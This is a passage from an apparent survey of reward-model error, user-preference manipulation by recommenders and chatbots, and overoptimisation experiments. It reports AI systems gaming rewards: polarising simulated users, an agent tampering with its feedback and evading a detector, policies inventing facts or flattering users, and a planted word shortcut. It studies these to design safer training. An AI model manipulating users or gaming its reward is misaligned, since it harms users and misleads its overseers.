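Suppose a news app shows a user one item in each of ten rounds. The user clicks calm items with probability 0.5 and provocative items with probability 0.4. After seeing three provocative items, the user acquires a taste for them and clicks later ones with probability 0.8. The probability for calm items stays at 0.5.

| Policy | Real clicks | Clicks predicted from initial tastes | Clicks predicted by a simulator with changing tastes |
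|---|---|---|---|
| Always calm | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Always provocative | 6.8 | 4.0 | 6.8 |

Always provoking earns 3 × 0.4 + 7 × 0.8 = 6.8 clicks on average. Compared with showing calm items, it loses 0.1 clicks in each of the first three rounds and gains 0.3 in each later round, so it breaks even after four rounds. A system that maximises only the next click would show calm items throughout, while one that maximises the ten-round total would provoke.

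The third column comes from a *frozen* reward model, fitted to the user's initial tastes and never updated. It scores every provocative item at 0.4, so provoking loses by a full click. The model underestimates the provoking policy by 2.8 clicks, and this error protects the user's original tastes. A simulator that correctly reproduces the change in tastes would remove that protection, because provoking would again be the better policy.

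Researchers describe such cases in terms of *incentives*. A training process creates an incentive for a behaviour if the behaviour raises the reward. The term does not imply that the system has motives, and a given algorithm may never learn the behaviour.

### User tampering

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2023) analyses the problem with a causal influence diagram, a graph whose arrows show how a system's decisions affect other variables and finally its reward. Recommenders usually keep a record of recent clicks and likes. The diagram adds the user's tastes, which the system never observes directly. To show why tastes matter, Kasirzadeh and Evans imagine two students, Alice and Bob, who clicked the same three articles on student politics. Alice is interested in politics, but Bob clicked because his friends were in the cover photos. Their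 records are identical, yet Alice is more likely to click an article on federal politics.

In the diagram, a recommendation can alter the user's tastes, the tastes affect later clicks, and the clicks determine the reward. Kasirzadeh and Evans call user tampering "learnable" if the system could raise its expected reward by altering those tastes. They say a recommender "exploits" user tampering if, in at least one situation, it recommends something different from what it would have recommended after the same training if recommendations had no effect on tastes. The provoking policy meets this definition because training would have favoured calm items if tastes had not changed. Researchers can run this comparison only in simulation, because they cannot switch off the effect of recommendations on real people.

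Their own simulation has five users and three news sources: left-wing, centrist and right-wing. The "strong left" user, for example, starts with a 0.4 probability of clicking a left-wing article and 0.1 for each of the others. An article from the opposing side makes users more likely to click articles from their own side, up to a maximum probability of 0.75. The recommender makes 30 recommendations per session and uses Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the long-run reward of each action in each state.

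For roughly the first quarter of the session, the trained recommender tested the two left-wing users' reactions to centrist and left-wing articles. In the second quarter it mostly showed them right-wing articles, which they seldom clicked. Seeing these articles made them more partisan, and the recommender then switched to left-wing articles, which they now clicked more often. It exploited user tampering with every user except the centrist.

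Kasirzadeh and Evans built the polarising effect into the simulation, as a much simplified version of findings from social media research. They chose a basic form of Q-learning because it provably converges on the best policy. The simulation therefore shows that a standard algorithm will find this strategy if users respond in this way. It does not show how strongly real users respond or whether a large commercial system would find the strategy.

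### Freezing the model of the user

*Agent Incentives* (2021) proposed rewarding a recommender for the clicks that a model predicts from users' original opinions. The recommender then gets no reward for changing those opinions, but is still rewarded for finding content that suits them. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) generalise the idea in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*. They call part of the environment "delicate" if it is hard to say what state it should be in and easy to do harm by deliberately changing it, as with political beliefs. Their objective counts every effect of an action on the reward except those that pass through the delicate part. To compute it, they replace the user's later tastes with those the user would have had under some default. The simplest version is a frozen model, which uses the user's current tastes as the default.

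This removes the incentive to change the user's tastes to get more clicks, but a policy can still change those tastes. Suppose the frozen model in the ten-round example overestimates the initial click rate for provocative items as 0.55 instead of 0.4. It then predicts 5.5 clicks from provocative items and 5.0 from calm ones. The policy therefore shows provocative items in every round, and the user's tastes shift even though training never rewarded the shift. The optimiser's curse makes such errors more likely to matter.

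Users' tastes can drift even when the model is accurate. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt tested their objectives on a simulated recommender whose users grow more interested in whatever topics they see. Tastes still drifted, but less than under ordinary training, with no meaningful loss of accuracy. Even random recommendations caused some drift. The method is safe only if the delicate part is "stable", meaning that side effects are unlikely to do harm, and Farquhar, Carey and Everitt concede that this seems hard to prove.

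A frozen model also leaves out changes that users make for themselves. Kasirzadeh and Evans give the example of someone who becomes interested in politics and clicks the few political articles that appear. A recommender with an outdated model would keep showing very few. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt's more flexible defaults can be based on a forecast of how tastes would have developed under a harmless policy, such as random recommendations. This requires knowing which changes would have happened anyway. Kasirzadeh and Evans regard that problem as unresolved, despite some progress by Carroll and colleagues in 2022 on estimating preference shifts.

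Refitting a model to recent clicks keeps it current but can bring back the policy's influence on users' tastes. Suppose the app estimates one click rate for provocative items across all its users, and a share q of them have already acquired the taste. The refitted rate is 0.4 + 0.4q, which exceeds 0.5 once q exceeds a quarter. The policy then shows provocative items to everyone, including users whose tastes had not yet changed.

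*Discovering Agents* (2022) objects that the original proposal can fail if designers fit the user model to past user data, as is common. The way people respond to influence then affects the model's predictions, and through them the policy. The recommender would adapt its behaviour to how its recommendations change people, which the frozen model was supposed to prevent. The causal diagram in *Agent Incentives* looks the same however the designers obtained the model, so it cannot by itself establish that the system is safe.

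### Incentives that appear through retraining

Repeated training can also reward long-term influence even when each learner is trained only for its immediate reward. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, call an incentive "hidden" if a behaviour would increase reward but the learning algorithm does not respond to that. They show that changing the training procedure can reveal such an incentive even if the reward stays the same.

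One test by Krueger and colleagues is a game in which a learner repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect. Cooperating lowers the learner's reward by half a point in the current round and raises it by one point in the next. A learner trained only for immediate reward should therefore defect, and under ordinary training it did. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, in which many learners run in parallel and copies of the best 20 per cent periodically replace the worst 20 per cent. In large populations, the learners often cooperated. Those that had recently cooperated tended to have higher scores when the procedure compared them, so it copied them more often.

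Q-learning without a population also kept cooperating in three of five runs, even though it too was set to value only immediate reward, so selection between learners was not the only cause. The learner usually repeated its previous action, so it tended to cooperate just when the reward for earlier cooperation arrived, which made cooperating look better than it was.

Provoking in the ten-round example, like cooperating in the game, brings a small loss now and a larger gain later. If a company trains several recommenders to get the next click, and each month replaces the weakest with copies of the strongest, it could therefore end up selecting the ones that change their users.

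Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news service whose users become more interested in any topic they see, and visit more often if they like the articles at the top. With population-based training, 20 recommenders learned faster and predicted clicks more accurately, but users' interests also changed faster and further. When recommenders of equal accuracy were compared, population-based training led to more change only among those that predicted more than 60 per cent of clicks correctly. A weak recommender might therefore pass a safety check that a better one trained in the same way would fail.

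Their proposed remedy, "context swapping", moves learners between copies of the environment, so that the later benefits of one learner's actions go to the next learner. In the game, it lowered cooperation to nearly its ordinary level in most settings, but it did not work in the news simulation. When Farquhar, Carey and Everitt repeated the news experiment, swapping slowed the drift in users' tastes at first. But it also made the recommenders more accurate in the end, and tastes eventually drifted more than they did without swapping.

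### Whose tastes should count

The ten-round example leaves open whether the user is worse off after acquiring the new taste. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) addresses this by letting the user's standard of evaluation change. Reinforcement learning usually assumes a single reward function R(s, a, s′), which scores taking action a in state s and arriving in state s′. Carroll and colleagues instead use R_θ, where θ is the user's "cognitive state", including preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's actions can change θ, so the same event may receive different scores at different times.

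In the paper's main example, a system can expose a user called Bob to conspiracy theories. Bob at first rates this at −100, but it turns him into a believer who rates further exposure at +100. A system that adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them loses 100 once and then gains 100 at every later step. If it runs for more than two steps, its best policy is to convert him.

Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for users who have two possible reward functions and can change irreversibly from one to the other. If the highest long-run average reward after the change exceeds the highest without it, every optimal policy causes the change once the time horizon is long enough. In the news example, these averages are 0.8 and 0.5, and any horizon above four rounds is long enough.

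Shortening the horizon doesn't always help. Clickbait gets an immediate click but reduces the user's trust later, so a system that optimizes only one step ahead will choose it. Avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

Carroll and colleagues then compare eight objectives, which differ in whose evaluation counts.

| Objective | Evaluation that counts | Cost |
|---|---|---|
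| Real-time reward | The user's evaluation at each step | Rewards moving users towards tastes that are easy to satisfy |
| Final reward | The user's evaluation at the end, applied to everything before | Ignores earlier objections, so it can reward manipulation even over a single step |
| Initial reward | The user's evaluation at the start | Can lock in early tastes or leave the later user unhappy |
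| Natural-shifts reward | The evaluations the user would have had without the system | Gives up on helping users improve on that path, and can still reward influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | Real-time evaluation, using only policies that leave the natural path unchanged | May allow little more than doing nothing |
| Myopic reward | The user's present evaluation of the next step only | Still allows clickbait, and makes the system less capable |
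| Privileged reward | One evaluation that the designers consider correct | Designers must choose it, and pursuing it can still move users away from it |
| ParetoUD | Every evaluation the user could come to hold, all of which must rate the policy at least as highly as inaction | Inaction may be the only policy that qualifies |

A frozen reward model comes closest to the initial-reward objective. Carroll and colleagues show its drawback with a case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life. An assistant that scores everything by his initial ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, however unhappy he becomes. The frozen model rewards an action that changes his tastes, because the action achieves what he originally wanted.

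Bob's case shows the risk of lock-in. If he already believes in conspiracy theories when the designers fit the model, the best policy under that model keeps him believing in them. Retraining may not correct this, since Bob would again say he wants to stay as he is.

They also say that the usual method of training chatbots on human comparisons resembles the final-reward objective, because people judge a reply after it has affected them. A chatbot can then win approval by flattering people or sounding authoritative. Williams and colleagues (2024) tested this possibility with chatbots and simulated users.

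These counterexamples use very small models, so they show that each objective can fail, not that it would fail in most products. They don't depend on model error, because Carroll and colleagues assume that the designer knows every reward function and how actions change it. The difficulty is deciding which changes are acceptable. An educational assistant or a therapy chatbot is valuable partly because it changes the user, and an objective that forbids all influence would rule out that benefit.

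### Decoupled approval

Another approach keeps real feedback but separates it from the effects of the action being judged. In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020), the system draws two actions, a and k, independently from the same policy. It carries out a and asks the user about k. The user's answer changes only the probability of k.

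Suppose a chatbot can send an honest reply, which the user would rate 3, or a flattering one, which the user would rate 2. Flattery also puts the user in a good mood, which adds 2 to the next rating. If users rate the reply they have just received, flattery gets 4 and honesty gets 3. If the chatbot instead sends each reply half the time and asks the user to rate a reply drawn independently of the one it sent, the good mood adds 1 on average to both ratings. Honesty then gets 4 and flattery gets 3, so training favours honesty.

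In the general case, let δ(s, k) be the user's true approval of action k in state s, and let c be the distortion caused by the action taken. The system changes its parameters φ by

Δφ = η · [δ(s, k) + c] · ∇ log π(k | s)

where η is the learning rate and ∇ log π(k | s) is the direction that makes k more likely. This direction averages zero over actions drawn from the policy. Since c does not depend on k, its contribution also averages zero, and the expected update is the same as with undistorted feedback.

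Uesato and colleagues tested the method in a three-dimensional game in which an agent collects apples. The distance between two blocks encodes its feedback, and the agent can push the blocks. They counted the episodes in which the feedback became seriously distorted.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
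| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Feedback the agent could not alter | 6% | 14.8 |

Switching to approval produced most of the improvement. Approval already accounts for long-term consequences, so the agent can optimise one step at a time. Decoupling reduced tampering further, to the level of an agent with secure feedback. Using a trained detector to penalise tampering did not work, because the agent learned to move each block a little at a time, which the detector often missed. It tampered in 84 per cent of episodes.

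The approval in these tests came from a neural network trained with access to the true rewards, so the tests don't show how well people would provide it. The proof also requires the distortion to raise or lower the ratings of all actions equally. A good mood might come close to doing this, but an acquired taste does not. In the news example, three provocative items raise the user's approval of provocative items without changing their approval of calm ones, so the distortion does not cancel out. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption is too strong for many real settings. Decoupling also requires people to judge actions that the system did not take, which clicks cannot provide.

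### Formal work since 2025

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) develops the approval approach for systems that carry out long tasks. At each step, the system maximises its immediate reward plus an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later, without counting later rewards. *MONA* proves that this removes the incentive to control future states and rewards, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning retains it. In the news example, an overseer who disapproved of provoking people could make every provocative item a losing choice from the first round.

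The overseer must judge actions by their predicted effects. If approval depends on how actions turned out, for instance on the ten-round click total, the incentive to plan for that total can return, as Farquhar and colleagues observed in their experiments. The method also cannot prevent a single flattering reply from winning approval, and it excludes good strategies whose value the overseer cannot foresee. Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend it for present systems, whose risks they consider limited.

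Users may also respond strategically. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) models people's opinions as depending on their original views, the people around them and, if they click, the recommended content. In this model, clicking brings a benefit such as entertainment but pulls the user's opinion towards the content, so some users ignore recommendations to limit the drift. A user who doesn't click could therefore be someone who would enjoy the item but does not want to be changed by it. A reward model that corrected for such missing clicks might override the user's attempt to resist.

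Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, question whether users have original tastes to preserve. They cite psychological research in which people's preferences depend on how the researcher asks. For example, a medical treatment seems more attractive when described by its survival rate than by its death rate. People also hold several kinds of preference at once, from momentary wants to long-term values, and these can conflict. On this view, a frozen model preserves whichever preferences its designers measured, which for a model of clicks are mostly momentary wants.

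Kanwal and Tran argue that because influence is unavoidable, designers should regulate how preferences change. They propose that changes should be coherent, well informed, free of manipulation and acceptable to the person on reflection. These criteria would rule out converting Bob but permit a good tutor. Applying them still requires deciding what counts as manipulation and whose reflection settles the matter, and Carroll and colleagues found this kind of choice hard to avoid. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) observes that alignment methods still tend to assume fixed preferences, either by adopting one set of values as a permanent target or by personalising a system to what its user currently seems to want.

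## Experiments in which the true reward is known

The theory explains why optimising predicted reactions can make real ones worse, but not how much a developer can optimise a language model before that happens. Measuring this directly would require people's reactions to thousands of outputs at every stage of training, which is expensive. Researchers therefore use a large reward model in place of people and treat its scores as the true reward.

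### Gold and proxy reward models

Gao, Schulman and Hilton introduced this design at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Their "gold" reward model had 6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. A policy with 1.2 billion parameters wrote pairs of replies to the same prompts, and the reply with the higher gold score counted as preferred. A smaller "proxy" reward model, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, learned to predict these preferences from up to 90,000 comparisons. Gao and colleagues then optimised the policy against the proxy and recorded both scores throughout. The gold score did not influence this last stage, so any gap that opened between the two scores was model error.

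Researchers usually make the gold model much larger than the proxy. According to *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), this imitates the real situation, in which human preferences are too complex for a network of limited size to capture.

Gao and colleagues optimised the policy in two ways. They used reinforcement learning, which changes the policy's parameters, and *best-of-n selection*, in which the system draws n replies to a prompt and outputs the one with the highest proxy score, without changing the parameters.

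The KL divergence of best-of-n has a simple formula. Let u be the share of the policy's replies that score below the chosen one. For a single random reply, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of n replies, the probability density of u is n·uⁿ⁻¹, so high values become more likely. The KL divergence is the average of log(n·uⁿ⁻¹) under that density. Since log u averages −1/n, this gives

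KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 16, the formula gives 2.77 − 0.94, or about 1.84 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). It gives 5.9 nats for n = 1,000 and 10.0 for n = 60,000. The formula is exact if no two replies have the same score and is otherwise an upper limit.

Gao and colleagues show the replies that best-of-n chose for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" using a proxy with 12 million parameters. With ten candidates, it chose "A sponge", which had a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. With 100 candidates, it chose a reply about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. With 30,000 candidates, it chose a reply about a pothole, with a proxy score of 0.95 and a gold score of 0.55.

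### What a gold model leaves out

The gold model scored "pothole" above "sponge", the usual answer to the riddle. This design defines the gold score as the true reward, so that ranking cannot count as a mistake and there is no signal error. In the job application example, users liked reply B, the smoother rewrite with the wrong company name. If the gold model also scored B above A, a move from A to B would count as a complete success.

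Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work. They mention a robot hand that learned from human feedback to place itself so that it only appeared to grasp a ball. A gold model that made the same misjudgement as the human raters would hide the problem.

The way a gold model scores outputs also stays fixed whatever the policy does, so these experiments cannot detect a policy that gains reward by changing what its users prefer. It may be easier, too, to train a proxy to imitate another neural network than to imitate people. Gao and colleagues raise this possibility because different reward models' scores may be substantially correlated. The experiments could then underestimate overoptimisation with real users.

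### The overoptimisation curves

In both kinds of optimisation, the gold score first rose and then fell while the proxy score kept rising. Gao and colleagues found that two short formulas fitted the gold score well. They use d, the square root of the KL divergence, as the measure of distance from the starting policy, whose gold score is set to zero:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

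The coefficient α describes how quickly the gold score improves at first, and β describes how quickly the improvement wears off. Both coefficients depend on the method and the proxy. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β), where it equals α²/(4β). For reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1).

With invented coefficients of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the best-of-n formula gives these values:

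| Number of candidates n | KL in nats | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 148 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Sixteen candidates are enough to achieve 90 per cent of the possible gain. Increasing the number of candidates from 148 to 60,000 loses a third of the gain and takes about 400 times as much computation.

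Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 candidates, then tested it with up to 60,000, where it predicted the gold scores well. The formula for reinforcement learning is known to be flawed near the starting point, where its slope is infinite. Neither formula fit the proxy scores satisfactorily, so a developer who sees only the proxy cannot use them to find where the gold score peaks.

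If the proxy's errors were independent and normally distributed, the gold score would keep rising with the proxy score rather than peak and fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to outputs unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, the proxy may keep rewarding length beyond the point where it helps. Heavy-tailed errors could also stop the gold score from rising steadily.

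Optimising against a proxy does not always raise the true reward at first. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) uses an artificial case with a handful of possible outputs, so that every probability and reward can be calculated exactly. The starting policy has a true reward of 0.31. One proxy overrates two poor outputs that the policy seldom produces. Optimising the policy against this proxy raises the true reward to about 0.67 and later lowers it to 0.40. Using the proxy to select among more and more samples raises the true reward to 0.68 and then lowers it towards 0.10. A second proxy makes its largest error on an output that is already common, and the true reward falls from the beginning, so stopping early does not help.

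Some methods train the policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits these methods when GPT-4's verdicts replace the gold score. A quadratic curve in d fitted about equally well, so the exact formula matters less than the rise and fall both describe.

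### Larger proxies, more labels and the KL penalty

Larger proxies led to higher gold scores. Under reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could use the same α for every proxy size, while β shrank smoothly as the proxy grew. The early gains were therefore similar, but larger proxies could be optimised further before the gold score began to fall.

More labels also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, proxies of every size did little better than guessing. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times did not change the gold score, whereas training on 8,000 different comparisons improved it substantially. Larger policies did not seem to exploit the proxy more, though this result rests on only two policy sizes. The policy with 6 billion parameters started from a higher gold score than the smaller one and gained less, but its score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

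The KL penalty, though widely used, did not change the gold score at any given distance from the starting policy. A stronger penalty made the policy settle at a shorter distance, as stopping the training earlier would have done. The penalty also raised the proxy score at a given distance, which widened the gap between the two scores. For these reasons, Gao and colleagues set the penalty to zero in their other experiments, although they warn that the finding could depend on their training settings.

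Early stopping is still useful if the developer knows when to stop. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how the right distance depends on the number of comparisons. They model gold rewards as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If the developer has M comparisons and allows a KL divergence of K, the average gain in gold reward is at most

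σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where p is the share of all possible replies that are relevant to a given prompt. M comparisons involve at most 2M different replies, and in this model they carry no information about the others. The best of N normal draws lies on average no more than σ√(2 log N) above the mean, which is why the number of labels enters through a logarithm. Suppose p is 0.01. With 10,000 comparisons the limit stops rising at a KL divergence of 5.3 nats, and with 100,000 at 7.6. A tenfold increase in labels therefore justifies only a little more optimisation.

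Their experiment used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies from the Qwen3 family with 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons (M). For each proxy, they found the best gold score across all values of n up to 8,192. With the smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in these peaks, compared with 99.0 per cent for log M and 57.1 per cent for M. The square root fitted clearly better than log M only for the two larger proxies. If the peak gain were exactly proportional to √(log M), increasing M from 600 to 300,000 would raise it by only about 40 per cent.

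Aouad and colleagues also made the labels noisy, so that a third contradicted the gold scores. The same pattern held, with a slightly looser fit. They approximated the ideal result of reinforcement learning by reweighting samples from the starting policy, rather than using it to train any policies.

### Recent models

Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, repeated the design with policies and proxies of 1 to 2 billion parameters from the Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 families. The truth was the average score of two gold models, each with 8 billion parameters. Over 600 steps of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, the proxy score kept rising while the gold score levelled off. Wang and colleagues measure the wasted share of the gain as

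1 − (gain in gold score) / (gain in proxy score)

It ranged from 41 to 66 per cent, depending on the pairing of policy and proxy. The gold score never fell more than 0.1 standard deviations below its peak. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the KL penalty, which stopped the policies from drifting further. This agrees with Gao and colleagues' view of the penalty as a form of early stopping, since the penalty prevented a collapse but left a large gap between the two scores. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) shows by calculation that the effect of the proxy's errors grows exponentially as the penalty weakens.

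A policy's behaviour can change greatly while its gold score stays flat. Wang and colleagues asked their policies about 300 nonexistent things, including studies, laws and towns. They also asked real factual questions and counted how many the policies left unanswered.

| Policy | Proxy used in training | Invented details about nonexistent things | Real questions left unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|
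| Qwen | None (starting policy) | 83% | 10% |
| Qwen | Qwen | 97% | 10% |
| Qwen | Llama | 17% | 67% |
| Llama | None (starting policy) | 95% | 21% |
| Llama | Qwen | 100% | 10% |
| Llama | Llama | 30% | 98% |

The Qwen proxy was more accurate than the Llama proxy when both were trained on the same amount of data, so Wang and colleagues trained it on fewer comparisons from the shared pool. Both proxies were then 79.8 per cent accurate on new comparisons. Yet policies trained against the Qwen proxy, which gave high scores to confident detail, made things up almost every time. Policies trained against the Llama proxy, which gave high scores to signs of diligence, mostly explained how to look the answer up. Neither proxy could check facts, and a developer who knew only their accuracy could not have predicted which fault would appear.

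Researchers do not need a gold model when questions have correct answers. *Better Call Reward* (2026) reports on a legal reasoning model trained against a proxy reward. On 320 test questions, its accuracy fell by 43 percentage points. It got 141 questions wrong that it had answered correctly before training, and only 4 right that it had answered incorrectly. Its answers grew by 86 words on average and contained more citations and legal jargon. The decline began early, and a low KL divergence did not rule it out. On a smaller test set, accuracy was 50 per cent after 15 training steps and 33 per cent after 45, while the logged KL divergence was still below 0.01.

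### Combining several reward models

An *ensemble* is a group of reward models whose scores the system combines, for instance by taking their average or the lowest score. An ensemble helps when one model overrates a reply and the others don't, so the models need to make different mistakes. If five models have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1, the error of their average has a standard deviation of 0.45. If the correlation between their errors is 0.8, that standard deviation is 0.92, and the ensemble is barely better than a single model. Reward models built from the same pretrained network tend to share errors.

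The evidence on ensembles is mixed, and the method of combining the scores seems to matter. In the 2023 study of ensembles, averaging brought little benefit, while cautious rules such as using the lowest score looked more promising. Wang and colleagues tried the cautious rule with two proxies from different families. Two other language models preferred the resulting policy to the starting policy in 61.4 per cent of comparisons, compared with 66.6 per cent for the policy trained against one proxy. The ensemble's replies had grown to an average of 728 tokens, or word fragments; combining two proxies does not correct a preference for length that both share.

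Scores for separate qualities can also provide a second opinion. In *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) used a 7-billion-parameter gold model to test proxies on prompts unlike those in their training data. One existing remedy raised the gold score under reinforcement learning but lowered it under best-of-n, and a remedy that corrects only for length did the reverse. They then trained a single network to predict both an overall preference and ratings for qualities such as correctness and verbosity. This network gave the highest gold scores under both methods, even when the researchers used only its overall preference score to choose replies. Learning the separate ratings seems to have improved the network's internal representation of the replies.

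### Retraining the reward model on fresh outputs

A proxy becomes less reliable as the policy's outputs move away from those the proxy was trained on. The obvious remedy, which developers call *iterated RLHF*, is to collect new reactions to the current policy's outputs, retrain the proxy, and continue.

Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit from their own curve. Suppose that k rounds each cover a distance of d/k, and that each new proxy starts the curve afresh. Each round then adds (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)), and the total is

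R = d(α − β log d + β log k)

The gain from using k rounds instead of one is βd log k. The second round adds 0.69βd and the fourth adds 0.29βd, so each further round adds less. The formula assumes that α and β stay the same and that distances add up across rounds, neither of which Gao and colleagues tested.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran the experiment in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, using a gold model with 7 billion parameters, a policy with 410 million and main proxies with 70 million. In each of four rounds, they collected new comparisons for 1,000 instructions. After the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200 nats, but by the fourth it stayed positive even at large divergences. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, roughly as the formula suggests, and a small amount of overoptimisation remained.

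The details of the procedure mattered a great deal:

- Training each new proxy on the comparisons from all rounds worked best. Using only the latest ones, or a sample of fixed size, gave lower gold scores.
- Averaging the proxies from successive rounds did no better than using the newest. With proxies of 160 million parameters, however, ensembles came close to the results of pooling all the data.
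- Restarting the policy from its original state in every round was the most reliable choice. Policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover, and in the third and fourth rounds their average gold score did not rise above zero.

The last result matters for products that continuously update a live policy, because an overoptimised policy produces less varied outputs, which leaves fewer good replies for a better reward model to reinforce.

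Updating a proxy with fresh labels can also help only briefly. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), a stronger "expert" model supplied the true scores. Each update made the proxy agree with the expert again, but the policy always overoptimised the updated proxy within 200 training steps. The policy took longer to overoptimise a proxy that also learned to reproduce the expert's written comments, perhaps because a score alone conveys little about why a reply is good.

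Wang and colleagues mixed modelled and true rewards. At random points during training, they replaced a reply's modelled reward with its true reward, and subtracted a penalty if the modelled reward had exceeded the true one by more than a set margin. With the average penalty held constant, checking 20 per cent of replies with a small penalty raised the win rate against the starting policy from 66.6 to 71.4 per cent, while checking 2 per cent with a penalty ten times as large raised it only to 67.2 per cent. The rare, large penalties produced erratic updates in which a few replies dominated.

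In a real product, a person would have to make each check. The training run involved about 307,000 replies, so checking a fifth of them would take some 61,000 judgements, which is comparable to the number of labels used to train many of the proxies in these studies.

### Why the most accurate reward model may not be the best teacher

Developers usually judge a reward model by its *accuracy*, the share of reply pairs it ranks correctly. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that accuracy alone is a poor guide for reinforcement learning. The policy learns from differences between the scores of its own likely replies. A reward model can rank these replies perfectly yet give them nearly equal scores, using most of its scale to separate them from replies the policy never writes. Training then moves the policy in the right direction, but very slowly.

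Razin and colleagues define *reward variance* as the spread of scores over the policy's likely replies. They prove that raising the expected reward by a fixed amount takes time at least proportional to the variance to the power −1/3. Cutting the variance to a thousandth therefore makes the minimum training time ten times as long. The result applies to both the true and the predicted reward.

The main experiment trained a policy with 2.8 billion parameters and used a published reward model as the true reward. Five proxies were built from different mixtures of replies, some written by the policy and some by other models. An additional, artificial reward model compressed the true scores into a narrower range without changing their order. The table shows three of the proxies, the compressed model and the true reward.

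| Reward used in training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's replies | Accuracy on other models' replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy trained only on the policy's replies | 0.63 | 66% | 63% |
| Proxy trained on half of each | 0.56 | 64% | 76% |
| Proxy trained only on other models' replies | 0.31 | 59% | 76% |
| Squeezed true reward | 0.11 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.26 | 100% | 100% |

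The squeezed reward improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate proxies did. In the first couple of passes through the data, training on one proxy raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward itself. Across the reward models, the improvement in true reward after one pass had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own replies. The average of variance and accuracy predicted the improvement best, with a correlation of 0.94. These correlations come from a handful of reward models, including one designed to be accurate and slow, so the negative correlation may not hold generally.

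The advantage of the inaccurate proxies was temporary. With longer training, the true reward of policies trained on them levelled off sooner and sometimes fell. Razin and colleagues found that proxies with high accuracy on other models' replies but low accuracy on the policy's own trained the policy poorly and tended to cause reward hacking. Public tests of reward models typically use replies from other models, so they can miss this weakness. The best reward model also differed between policies.

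Accuracy is a good measure of a reward model used for best-of-n. Only the order of the candidates matters in best-of-n, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal, however close its scores are.

### Planting a shortcut

Researchers can deliberately put an error in the reward instead of waiting for a policy to find one. Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025) did this in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* to test whether models exploit a faulty reward sooner when they write out their reasoning before replying. They trained two versions of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, one that reasoned first and one that replied directly. They added half a standard deviation to the score of any reply containing the word "absolutely".

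| Training step | Direct replies containing the word | Replies after reasoning containing the word |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 1% |
| 40 | 3% | 15% |
| 70 | 19% | 96% |
| 100 | 95% | 96% |

The reasoning version learned the shortcut about 30 steps earlier, which could matter to a developer who stops training early, but by step 100 there was no real difference. The test is weak evidence of how the two kinds of model would compare on harder shortcuts, because it covers only one word and one pair of models, and a bonus for a single common word is much easier to find by chance than a subtle flaw in a reward model.

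Bhaskar and colleagues also looked for habits that emerged without a planted bonus. Training lengthened the replies of both versions by about 170 words. The direct version added roughly seven bullet points per reply and the reasoning version three. The share of replies in which the model praised its own answer rose by 22 percentage points in the reasoning version and 11 in the direct version. The share ending with a question that invited the user to continue rose by 23 and 18 points, respectively. It is less certain than in the planted test that these habits are errors, because some users may like bullet points or a closing question, and there was no gold score for what they would have preferred.

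## Experiments with simulated users

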